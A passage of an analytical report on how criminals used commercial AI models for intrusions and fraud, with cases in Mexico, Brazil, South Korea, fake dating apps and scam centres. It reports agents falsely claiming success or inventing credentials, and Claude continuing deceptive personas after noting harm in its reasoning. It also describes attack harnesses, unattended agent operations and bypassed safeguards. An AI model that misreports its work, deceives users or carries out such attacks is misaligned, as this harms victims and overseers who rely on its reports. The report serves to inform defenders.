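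Files like these fill some of the gaps in a developer's report. An attacker's server may hold conversations with several companies' models, along with the tools and the stolen data. Investigators can also see where an attack got stuck, which Anthropic hardly mentioned in its report on GTG-2002. Anthropic published simulated session records. Outside investigators have the real ones, but they mostly publish summaries.

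This evidence is limited because it covers only careless attackers. An agent's notes may also overstate its results, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage case, so a note about a successful break-in needs supporting evidence from the victim's side. The security firms also sell products, and some of the reports below recommend those products against the attacks they describe.

### The Mexican government breaches

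Between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026, a Spanish-speaking attacker, possibly a group, used Claude to break into six Mexican government bodies. *Vibe Hacking*, a TrendAI paper published by the security firm Trend Micro, calls the attacker SHADOW-AETHER-040. The wider campaign began in late 2025 and also hit financial, aviation and retail companies in Latin America.

TrendAI found one of an attacker's control servers, which exposed the attacker's conversations with an AI agent. The details matched an earlier press account of a group using an AI agent to break into government bodies. A fuller report later included technical indicators, which TrendAI used to confirm that this was the same group, so the press account and TrendAI's describe one operation.

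The attacker broke into six organizations but may have stolen data from fewer. TrendAI writes that the intrusions led to the theft of the targeted data only in some cases, and it doesn't say how many.

The attacker used a command-line tool that passed instructions to Claude and ran the commands Claude sent back. Ordinary scanning software checked the victims' public servers for weaknesses. Once the attacker had a foothold, the agent set up a connection that let it work on machines deeper in the network. The attacker had also given the agent access to two services that security professionals use, one that finds systems exposed to the internet and one that catalogues software flaws.

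For each victim, the attacker created a folder and told the agent to write down what it had done and learned. The agent could read these notes later and continue with unfinished tasks. The notes served much the same purpose as the memory in the GTG-10007 harness, but with little more than text files.

Much of the agent's work was searching logs, settings and application code for passwords and internal addresses, and databases for tables that might contain login details. TrendAI counts this among the main advantages of using an agent, because it would take a person a long time by hand. Attackers are therefore more likely to find and use an administrator's small oversight, such as a password left in a settings file.

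The agent also wrote scripts as it needed them. TrendAI argues that this makes an attack harder to detect, since many security products look for known hacking tools and each new script is different. This is true of the scripts, but the attacker also used several well-known public tools, which these products are more likely to recognise.

TrendAI found a program, not discussed in the earlier reports, for controlling infected machines. It had several signs of AI authorship: comments explaining the code to a user, notes on what had changed since the previous version, emoji in the messages and unusually thorough error handling. The style is only supporting evidence here, because TrendAI also had the conversations.

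TrendAI introduces the campaign as one of the first it has seen in which agents carried out attacks from initial entry to data theft. In its detailed account, however, the attacker used the agent mainly as an assistant, watched what it did, and interrupted to correct it when it went in the wrong direction. As in the GTG-2002 case, the model ran commands under a person's direction, with much less independence than in the 34-hour token theft by the ShinyHunters affiliate.

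The conversations also show that Claude was cautious about government targets and often refused the attacker's requests, though this did not stop the campaign. Other attempts failed for technical reasons. In some networks, the agent could not get from the first machine to any other, which TrendAI attributes to the victims' strong security settings.

### Do the accounts of Mexico describe the same attacker?

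Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published an account of attacks in Mexico under the label CL-CRI-1131. It overlaps with TrendAI's account, but the two firms looked at different months and had different evidence.

| | TrendAI | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | SHADOW-AETHER-040 | CL-CRI-1131 |
| Period | Government break-ins from December 27, 2025 to January 4, 2026 | An intrusion in April 2026; supporting servers from February to June |
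| Victims | Six Mexican government bodies; companies in Latin America | A transport organisation; ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador |
| Evidence of AI use | Conversations between attacker and agent | A chat interface on the attackers' server; the pattern of their scripts |
| Models | Claude | Claude and GPT-4.1, according to earlier reports by other firms |

Unit 42 connects CL-CRI-1131 to a report by the firm Gambit on the breach of the Mexican government's systems, and to a campaign that another firm, CloudSEK, calls Operation Escaneo. The fuller report that TrendAI used to confirm its match seems likely to be Gambit's. If so, TrendAI and Unit 42 are probably describing the same attacker at different times. However, neither firm equates its label with the other's, and the six break-ins ended almost two months before the earliest server certificate that Unit 42 lists.

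Adding the two lists of victims together could count some ministries twice. Unit 42 also inferred some of the intended targets from the names in the attackers' web addresses, one of which contained the Spanish word for vaccines. Such a name shows what the attackers were interested in, but not whether they gained access.

The evidence that a model helped is weaker in Unit 42's account. During the April intrusion, investigators watched the attacker try repeatedly to copy a file of login data, using a series of numbered scripts. A later script added a check that it had permission to write to the folder. Unit 42 considers this trial and error consistent with someone pasting error messages into a chatbot and running the corrected scripts, but it is also consistent with someone fixing their own scripts by hand.

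Better evidence comes from the server, which hosted NextChat, free software for talking to several companies' models from one web page. It lets attackers compare the models' answers and keep their conversations on a machine they control. From this and the failed scripts, Unit 42 concluded that models had written the workarounds, and that one workaround eventually got the data out.

Unit 42 writes that the open server exposed the attackers' prompt history, but it does not describe any particular exchange, and it bases its argument on the scripts and the presence of NextChat. TrendAI's account is therefore the better source on what the model did in Mexico. Unit 42's account is more useful for showing that related servers were still active in June, months after the first breaches.

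### The Brazilian financial cases

Both firms also found a campaign against Brazilian financial organisations. TrendAI noticed it in April 2026 and named it SHADOW-AETHER-064, while Unit 42 calls the activity it saw CL-CRI-1163. These two labels are easier to connect than those in the Mexican case because both reports describe the same custom-built tool for passing traffic into a victim's network, developed through nine numbered versions.

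TrendAI saw the attackers take over vulnerable web servers, while Unit 42 traced an intrusion in February to an email with an attachment presented as a job applicant's résumé. Unit 42 treats the email campaign as an extension of the server attacks that others had reported.

According to TrendAI, the agent searched for exposed services, collected passwords from settings files, created new accounts and raised their privileges, and copied data out of the victims' databases. The investigators inferred this from attack scripts, some of which contained reasoning about what to do next. Agents often write out such reasoning as they work, which people rarely do in a script meant to run once.

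Unit 42 found hundreds of scripts in an open directory. It took many of the filenames as signs that a model had been used, because they included adjectives such as "creative" and "careful" or ended in a word for output. Somebody seems to have been saving a model's successive suggestions. The filenames alone would be weak evidence for this, but the reasoning that TrendAI found inside the scripts makes it more convincing.

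The attackers also tried to install all nine versions of their tool within two hours. A model could have been rewriting the tool very quickly after each failure, or the attackers could have been trying versions they had already made. Either way, the tool kept failing, so having a model available did not make the intrusion go smoothly.

TrendAI says it could not identify the AI service the Brazilian attackers used. Unit 42 says both campaigns it reported relied on commercial models, but it doesn't name one for the Brazilian campaign. That campaign is good evidence that criminals used AI in break-ins, but it may not be a case of misuse of a commercial model, since an open-weight model could also have produced these scripts.

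TrendAI at first suspected that the Mexican and Brazilian attackers were connected, because they used many of the same public tools and the same method of letting an agent reach computers inside the network. It eventually distinguished them by language, since one used Spanish and the other Portuguese, and suggested that the overlap might be a coincidence. Unit 42 also treats its two campaigns as separate, but it found that they shared some of the servers that relayed their traffic.

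Both firms see independent groups arriving at the same way of working. Agents might help to explain this, because two attackers who ask similar models for help with similar problems may get similar suggestions, including the same popular tools. If so, investigators will find it harder to recognise a group by its habits, which has been a common way of linking attacks. The shared relay servers need another explanation, such as a common supplier or contact between the groups.

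### The attacks on South Korean banks

News of break-ins at South Korean financial companies emerged on September 30, 2026. Within days, President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that attackers had used AI agents in at least some of them. He added that AI had made hacking easy for people without specialised skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

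The published totals measure different things. At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media by October 9, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Smalley counts at least seven institutions that were breached, reportedly exposing the data of at least 68,000 people.

Of the large banks that gave numbers, Shinhan Bank had the most customers affected, about 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). If the total of 68,000 is right, most of the people affected were customers of other institutions. The information exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which a fraudster could use to make a false loan offer convincing.

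Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX, an attack framework that the FBI later warned about in November. A Chinese security engineer had put it on GitHub earlier in the year as a tool for security testing. It has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

On October 7, 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* that it had found servers used in the campaign. Open directories on the servers contained ARTEX's settings, Claude Code session histories and Claude memory files. CrowdStrike linked these records to the attacks with high confidence because the targets in them overlapped with banks that the press had already named.

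The Korean case is better supported than most because investigators on the victims' side and a company examining the attacker's server both identified ARTEX. But they haven't shown that one person was responsible for every bank's breach. Financial authorities found 33 internet addresses used in the attacks, which could belong to one attacker with many servers or to several attackers.

Claude's role in the attacks is less clear than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays reporting by BleepingComputer, CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker probably reached that model through a reseller. The attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 for some additional Claude Code sessions.

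This is possible because Claude Code is a harness that users can connect to another company's model. So a Claude Code history proves that somebody used Anthropic's software, but not that Claude produced the answers. Bot Mutiny notes that the published account does not identify the model behind the remaining sessions. CrowdStrike does list Claude among the models used. Anthropic did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

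The attacker had kept the records of the different models in one place, so CrowdStrike could piece together activity that no single developer could have reconstructed from its own logs.

CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. In the sessions, the attacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data and asked for help finding Korean groups that trade in it on Telegram. BleepingComputer reported that the records contained no specific plan for making money. These accounts are consistent if the attacker stole the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The extortionist in GTG-2002, by contrast, had Claude draw up a plan for making money from each victim.

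In one session, the user asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher, with an age, an education and a location in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike believed that these details, which described a 26-year-old in China, were probably the attacker's own, but it could not confirm the link, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A résumé in a chat history is weak grounds for naming anyone, because the attacker might have written it for someone else or made it up. CrowdStrike nevertheless published a phone number in its report, and the man who answered it told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. Personal details like these are among the most useful things an investigator can find on an open server, but mistakes about them are especially harmful.

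ARTEX's developer responded by ending public releases and support. The tool's GitHub page also disappeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This makes the tool harder to obtain, but people who already downloaded it can keep using it.

The Brazilian campaign came several months before the Korean breaches, and one of GTG-2002's victims in 2025 was a financial institution, although Smalley calls the Korean breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The Korean case stands out because so many banks in one country reported attacks within about two weeks. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that agents had let one person target many organisations in a very short time.

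### How elaborate does the software have to be?

On October 21, CrowdStrike published a study of four groups that had used agents in 2026 to make decisions and execute commands during attacks. Two had sophisticated harnesses and two had simpler ones. The groups with simpler harnesses still broke into many organisations, according to Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*.

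CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such attacks on a larger scale is the budget for tokens, rather than engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work, and an agent that examines hundreds of systems has to read and write a great many of them. The hacktivist in GTG-50029 avoided paying for tokens by using stolen API keys.

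The Mexican breaches support the point about engineering, since a command-line tool and folders of notes were enough to breach six government bodies. They also suggest two limits that a larger budget would not remove. The attacker had to keep watching and correcting the agent, which restricts how many victims one person can handle at a time. The agent also failed to make progress in the better-protected networks.

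CrowdStrike also warned that hackers with little skill are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. But skilled attackers may also use a simple harness. The attacker in Mexico could tell when the agent was going wrong, which a beginner might not have noticed.

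## How have criminals used commercial models for fraud?

Fraudsters use models to produce words or pictures that a person will believe, whereas hackers mostly use them to produce commands and code. The fraudster may want a flirtatious message, a career history or a letter from a lawyer. A request for any one of these can look innocent by itself, because honest people also ask for help with love letters and job applications. The lie may be somewhere the model's developer can't see, such as in an app's advertising.

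Some fraud also involves hacking. In July 2026 the security firm Elastic described a group that infected the computers of Mexican bank customers, waited for them to open a banking session and then pushed them to call a fake support line. Elastic concluded that a language model had written most of the group's tools, while people watched the infected machines and decided what to do next (Tarre, 2026, *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico*). Elastic did not identify the model, so it may not have been a commercial one. In the cases below, criminals used commercial models for the deception itself.

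### A network of fake dating apps

An app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles that users swiped through were invented people whose messages Claude wrote. The users were mainly in the United States.

Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly two every second. That is about 500 messages per persona, or 36 a day, which a person could easily type. With Claude, the studio could run thousands of personas at once without paying someone to operate each one.

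Divided among the at least 25,000 people contacted, the total is at most about 94 messages each, or six to seven a day. The number probably varied widely, with some people leaving after a few messages and others chatting for hundreds.

Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app, so the studio earned more the longer people kept talking. In a traditional romance scam, the invented lover eventually has to ask for money, which may arouse suspicion. These personas did not need to ask, because the app charged users directly.

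The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of stages of conversation. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits, supplied pre-recorded video, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio also hid parts of the apps from Apple's and Google's reviewers.

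### Why did the studio pay real people?

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They handled tasks that Claude could not, and Anthropic says their main purpose was to convince users that the apps were authentic.

Anyone who suspects a bot is likely to ask for a video call. If every match made excuses, users would soon realize the app was deceiving them. But after one genuine call, a user has some reason to trust the other profiles and to assume that a match who refuses a call is just shy. The studio needed few real people, and each one cost money, which probably explains why it mixed in only one for every three personas. Anthropic does not say how the studio chose that ratio.

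The conversations handled by real people were also partly automated. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. Tapping a reply also stopped Claude from sending its own, which suggests that Claude answered for workers who were slow to respond. A user who had seen a real person on a video call may therefore still have been chatting with a model afterwards.

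The smaller model also rated the attractiveness of faces and checked photos and voice recordings, and an image-editing model produced pictures for the personas.

### Why did Claude stay in character?

Claude answered as the persona in nearly all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. It would have had little reason to refuse, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversations did not show how the studio made money or what it had told its users.

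In a small number of the sampled exchanges, however, Claude did identify the harm in its written reasoning, and its replies still continued in character. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Missing information can't fully explain these cases, because responding to someone in distress doesn't require knowledge of a payment scheme. Anthropic gives no count of these cases.

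The studio got its access mostly through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts, including some that the studio's employees held directly, and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other model developers.

### The Telegram bot for romance scammers

Anthropic calls the dating-app network a "cousin" of a 2025 case, in which somebody sold similar help to other scammers through a bot on the messaging app Telegram. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and gave them access to several companies' models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one best at emotionally intelligent replies. Other models generated images for the scammers' profiles.

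Users could ask the bot for messages suited to different stages of a romance scam, aimed at targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Awkward language is a common warning sign of such scams, and Anthropic believes Claude helped non-native speakers avoid it. The bot's own messages were mostly in Chinese.

The two cases are hard to compare in size because the 10,000 were users of the bot, each of whom could have been writing to several victims or to none, while the 25,000 were people who talked to the personas. The bigger change was that the scammers had less to do. Claude kept up the conversations on the dating apps by itself, whereas a person using the bot still had to decide what to ask for and pass the answer on to the victim.

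In August 2025, Anthropic reported three other criminal services for fraudsters, none of which had to use Claude to talk to victims. One person ran an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards and used Claude Code to build software that checked which cards still worked. Another sold synthetic identities. A third used Claude to turn stolen browsing records into profiles of potential victims and showed the results on a Russian-speaking hacking forum.

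### North Korean workers with borrowed skills

The North Korean operatives who took remote jobs at American technology companies had to keep up their deception for much longer than a typical scammer. They used Claude to invent educations and careers, tailor their résumés to specific jobs and prepare for interviews. Some also used it during live coding tests. Once they were hired, they needed its help to do the work.

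Anthropic classified 61% of the accounts' activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as other programming and scripting, 10% as interview preparation, and 3% as work on servers and databases. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. The fraud therefore consisted mostly of ordinary programming, which would have been acceptable from an employee who had given their real name.

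Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Their questions are better evidence for this than heavy use would be, since many competent programmers now leave most of their coding to a model. In Anthropic's simulated examples, one user asks how to use Outlook and another asks what a message about the season's first picnic means.

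North Korea traditionally trained such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send abroad. Anthropic argues that Claude and other models have removed this limit and that one worker can now probably hold several jobs at once. But Anthropic predicts this from what the accounts asked for, and it does not say how many workers there were before and after they had access to such models. OpenAI saw related activity at about the same time, and its June 2025 report also included deceptive employment schemes.

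Anthropic says the employers were satisfied with the work they received. This makes the fraud harder to notice than one in which no work is delivered.

### A fake patriot with a real audience

In the case Trend Micro calls "Patriot Bait", a Russian-speaking man posed on Telegram as an American military veteran. The company's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes him as low-skilled and working alone. His channel had about 17,000 subscribers and targeted Donald Trump's supporters and followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret elite and the insiders supposedly fighting it. Investigators could see how he worked because he had left his files exposed online.

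For more than four years, he filled the channel by forwarding other people's posts and linking to news stories. He began using AI in September 2025, first for pictures and later for text. Gemini rewrote news stories in the cryptic, military style of QAnon posts and sent them to him for approval, although he could also let the system publish them unreviewed. On its first night, the system posted every 20 minutes until morning, and a few words of Russian slang appeared in the veteran's English. Gemini then changed the program so that the channel stopped posting at night, American time, as if its author were asleep.

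He also had Gemini set up servers, fix programs and suggest likely variations on victims' passwords. One session with Gemini lasted about 16 hours. Investigators found that he had cracked 29 administrator accounts on websites, including those of gun shops, law offices and medical practices, and got into at least one company. Most of this resembled the attackers' use of coding agents in the intrusion cases, and the false persona gave him an audience to steal from.

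One fraudster who used Gemini offered his subscribers a cryptocurrency wallet with a welcome bonus. The wallet was actually a program that let him control their computers, and he emptied at least one person's wallets. He also planned a "pump and dump", in which a seller talks up the price of a token and then sells before it collapses. He asked Gemini how much he could earn once he had 5,000 active users, and its safeguards did not block the request because he had already bypassed them. The sale of his own token ended before it brought in any meaningful money.

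Trend Micro considers the channel operator's motive financial, since the channel did not promote Russian interests and he called his subscribers a Russian slang word for people who are easily fooled. It also argues that AI allowed him to do the work of a team. This is convincing for the writing and technical chores, where stolen access let him produce far more than before. It is less convincing for the audience, because he had run the channel for years before using Gemini to write for it, and he still had to persuade people to hand over their money.

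### Scam centres that used ChatGPT

Most of the fraud that OpenAI has described comes from organised networks that already had staff and established methods. OpenAI divides the method into three steps. The scammers contact someone (the "ping"), create a strong emotion such as love or panic (the "zing"), and then ask for money (the "sting").

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mainly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and create social media posts. One Cambodian network invited people, including an OpenAI investigator, to a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen supposed investors, some confident and some more hesitant, discussed an expert's advice. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

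In February 2026, OpenAI reported a more automated operation, which it called "Date Bait", that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media ads for an exclusive dating service led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human scammers and automated replies then kept the target interested until a "mentor" took over and assigned a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and ChatGPT produced daily reports that estimated its value for each target.

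The same report describes "False Witness", an operation that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, posed as real lawyers and the FBI, and offered to recover the lost money for a fee. They used ChatGPT to make fake attorney registrations and bar association cards, but most often to translate. Victims had to believe they were dealing with a lawyer, so it helped the scammers to write English as a lawyer would.

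OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described another Cambodian network, which OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers offered romance, investments and gambling bonuses, and posed as police officers demanding fines for serious crimes. They often combined these schemes, for example by using a dating profile to build trust before suggesting an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. They also used ChatGPT to forge passports, legal notices and purchase confirmations.

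Some of the people writing the messages may have been victims too. Users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but said criminal groups in the region are known to lure workers with job offers and force them to run scams. If labour is this cheap, a scam centre has less reason to automate its conversations than the dating-app studio had.

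OpenAI cautions against giving AI too much credit for a scam's success, because it found that how scammers reach their targets also plays a significant role, however much they use AI. In the Date Bait scam, paid ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining seem to have brought in much of the traffic.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that people also used ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams, millions of times a month. It estimated that this was up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. OpenAI said it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone who asked in every operation in the report.

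This is encouraging, but the ratio compares uses rather than money lost or saved. A scammer can translate one message and send it to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious text usually protects only themselves. OpenAI also can't count the scams it failed to recognise, and the words "up to" mean that three is its highest estimate.

### How much money did victims lose?

In most of these cases, nobody outside the scheme knows how much victims lost. Anthropic published no losses for the dating apps. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that Anthropic had also not named the studio or said whether any users had gone to the police, and that no one had independently verified its findings. Many users may not have realised that there was anything to report, since spending a little on coins and getting no date is common enough on honest apps.

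OpenAI's figures come mostly from the scammers. Their messages suggested that Date Bait was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. In False Witness and the July case, the scammers mentioned individual victims losing thousands. OpenAI could not verify these amounts, and scammers reporting to a boss may have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI describes the July network's total losses as unknown.

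The largest figure is for the North Korean scheme, which the FBI believes earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. That estimate covers the whole scheme, including workers who may never have used Claude. In Patriot Bait, Trend Micro confirmed at least one victim whose wallets were emptied but gave no amount, and described the financial results as apparently limited.

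KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported in September 2026 that losses to romance scams had risen 38% the previous year, and that older Americans had lost more than $500 million. These national figures do not separate scams that used a language model from scams that a person typed by hand.

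## How much of an attack does the model carry out?

The best-known estimate of a model's share in an attack comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

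The operators had built a harness that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. It mostly used ordinary open-source security programs. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the organisation's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested them and wrote up what it found. The operators then decided whether to go from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to get deeper into the network, and which data to take.

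Anthropic put the number of such decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. It seems to use "campaign" to mean the attack on a single target, since the operators started each campaign by entering a target.

### What does 80 to 90% measure?

The percentage of an attack that a model carries out could refer to its share of the steps, the time or the difficulty. If an agent runs 95 routine scans and a person makes five decisions, the agent has taken 95% of the steps. But if the hard part was knowing which weakness to try, the agent has supplied much less than 95% of the skill.

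Anthropic does not say which of these it means. It gives the model's share as a percentage of "tactical work" and the human share, 10 to 20%, as a percentage of "total effort", but defines neither term. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage.

The pace is good evidence that nobody was approving each step. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement first said thousands per second, which the company corrected a day later.) Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Neither observation shows whether Claude or its human operators did the difficult thinking.

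Two worked examples in the full report allow a rough check of whether the 80 to 90% figure is a share of working time. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spends five to 20 minutes. If Claude's shorter times go with the operator's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, Claude accounts for about 95 to 97% of the working time. The 80 to 90% is therefore probably not a simple share of time, unless it also includes work outside these examples, such as choosing targets. Building the harness must have taken skilled people a while, and it is unclear whether Anthropic counted that.

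The share of commands that a model runs is easier to define. The security firm Gambit found that Claude Code had run about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers in the Mexican breaches, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. The attacker's 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The operators of GTG-1002 stepped in far less often, perhaps half a dozen times per campaign, even though the figure for GTG-1002 looks close to 75%.

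Victims' logs are unlikely to give a better estimate of how much of an attack the model carried out. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that a single action looks almost the same whether a person is directing the agent or the agent is working alone. An estimate has to come from the developer's or the attacker's records.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited the 80 to 90% figure but did not count GTG-1002 as an end-to-end attack. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that some outside experts doubted GTG-1002 was as autonomous as Anthropic said.

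### Why did errors keep people involved?

In GTG-1002, Claude overstated its results and claimed to have login details that did not work. It occasionally made up data, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Mistakes like these set an attack back because each step depends on the one before. An agent that wrongly records a password as working may spend hours on a plan that needs it, and the failed logins may alert the victim. An agent that mistakes a public document for a secret one may stop searching too early. A person who reviews the results can catch both mistakes, but then the attack can go only as fast as that person can check.

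### Do newer models still make these errors?

Some models newer than those in GTG-1002 falsely report success, although most of the careful evidence comes from tests. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three automated hacking systems on 20 exercises involving publicly known software flaws and read the full records of all 360 runs. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of those met the criteria for success, so nearly half of the reports were false. In some of the false reports, the evidence did not support the claim. In others, the system had guessed the answer or reached it by an invalid route.

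Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, and found that the newer model improved some systems more than others. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes the same kind of error with two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. With each model, a hacking system submitted an invented answer to an exercise. These are isolated examples from one exercise, so they show that the error still occurs with newer models but not how common it is.

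A person working alongside the model does not catch every mistake either. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is a study of people using models for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. One participant submitted a report that gave the wrong machine as the source of some login details, although the supporting evidence showed the right one. In another case, the model left several earlier results out of its reports and found them only after the participant told it to look.

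Criminals have run into similar problems. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected session records that attackers had accidentally exposed, including some from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported the findings in August. One operator had AI build and run a bulk-email system, which produced implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The operator repeatedly noticed these and told the AI to investigate. Much of the work in these sessions went into fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had caused.

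Talos does not name the model in that case. The newest models may well make such errors less often in real attacks, but none of these studies can show how often they do.

Attackers have also started to automate the checking. In GTG-50020, the criminal operation that moved from hotel bookings to AI companies, the harness retested the agents' findings to confirm that the access worked before adding them to a report. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, told its agents to require evidence and tested newly found flaws on its own copies of the products. Software can easily check whether a password works, but checking whether a document is secret or worth money is harder to automate.

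Anthropic did not report comparable errors by Claude in its September 2026 hacking cases. Claude may have made fewer errors, automated checks may have caught them, or Anthropic may have left them out.

### From conversation to days of unattended work

The September 2026 cases range from conversations to operations that ran for days. In the conversational cases, people used Claude as an engineering assistant to help write malware, phishing kits or surveillance tools. Talos found someone with little understanding of programming using a model in much the same way to build a tool for knocking websites offline. The person described what they wanted and complained when it didn't work.

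In attacks where the model does more, it acts on victims' systems while a person chooses each target. Anthropic's example is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation whose methods match public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Under the operators' direction, Claude ran commands, collected login details and moved through networks.

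Some of GTG-20006's other work could run unattended. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, kept rebuilding it until it went unrecognised. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The operators intervened mostly to improve the instructions behind these routines. A single percentage for the whole operation would average tasks that people directed closely with tasks in which they were hardly involved.

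The amateur attacker described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) often gave Claude only vague goals and let it work out the steps. Such an attacker may start every session but still leave most of the technical choices to the model.

Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 at the far end of the range. In these operations, groups of agents attacked many victims at once, from finding weaknesses to stealing data, and could keep going for hours or days. One example is the 34-hour token theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate. In another, GTG-50020 found a method that worked against AI companies and used it on about 30 of them in roughly four days, with small adjustments for each.

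GTG-10007 ran thirteen agents on a schedule with nobody supervising them. These agents did some of the operation's least intrusive work, gathering material from websites, much of it public, including US military contract postings. The group's operators were more involved in the break-ins.

Two cases from other investigators also belong near this end. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus, in which more than a dozen specialised agents carried attacks from the first search to lasting access without human action. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. These attacks are close to the kind that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no reports of in February, though people still had to build the toolkit and decide how to use it.

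The second is a ransomware attack on a company, described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Agents got through the company's layers of defence in less than 10 hours, reading the results of each step and changing their plans in response. Unit 42 estimates that people would normally need about two weeks for an intrusion like this. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, and said during negotiations that they had used frontier AI models.

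### Which decisions did people keep?

Anthropic found that even in the most autonomous operations, people stayed heavily involved in the decisions it says mattered most to them: choosing targets, reviewing results and making money.

Choosing targets is the least clear-cut of the three. In GTG-10007, each round of automated scanning added targets to the list for the next, so people set the general direction while software supplied many of the specific targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an attacker who sent an agent a single instruction through Telegram. The agent then chose its own targets by weighing how serious a flaw was against how widely people used the product. It used a DeepSeek model and an open-source framework called Hermes. Attackers inside Thailand's finance ministry had also set Hermes to run commands without waiting for approval,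 according to the news site The Record.

The errors described above gave people a practical reason to keep reviewing results. They probably had other reasons for keeping the decisions about money in later cases, since Claude had already shown in GTG-2002 that a model could work out ransom demands. A criminal has more at stake when choosing a buyer or negotiating with a victim, because a mistake could cost them the whole payment. These decisions also take little time compared with the technical work, so there is less to gain from handing them to a model.

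### Are autonomy and harm separate?

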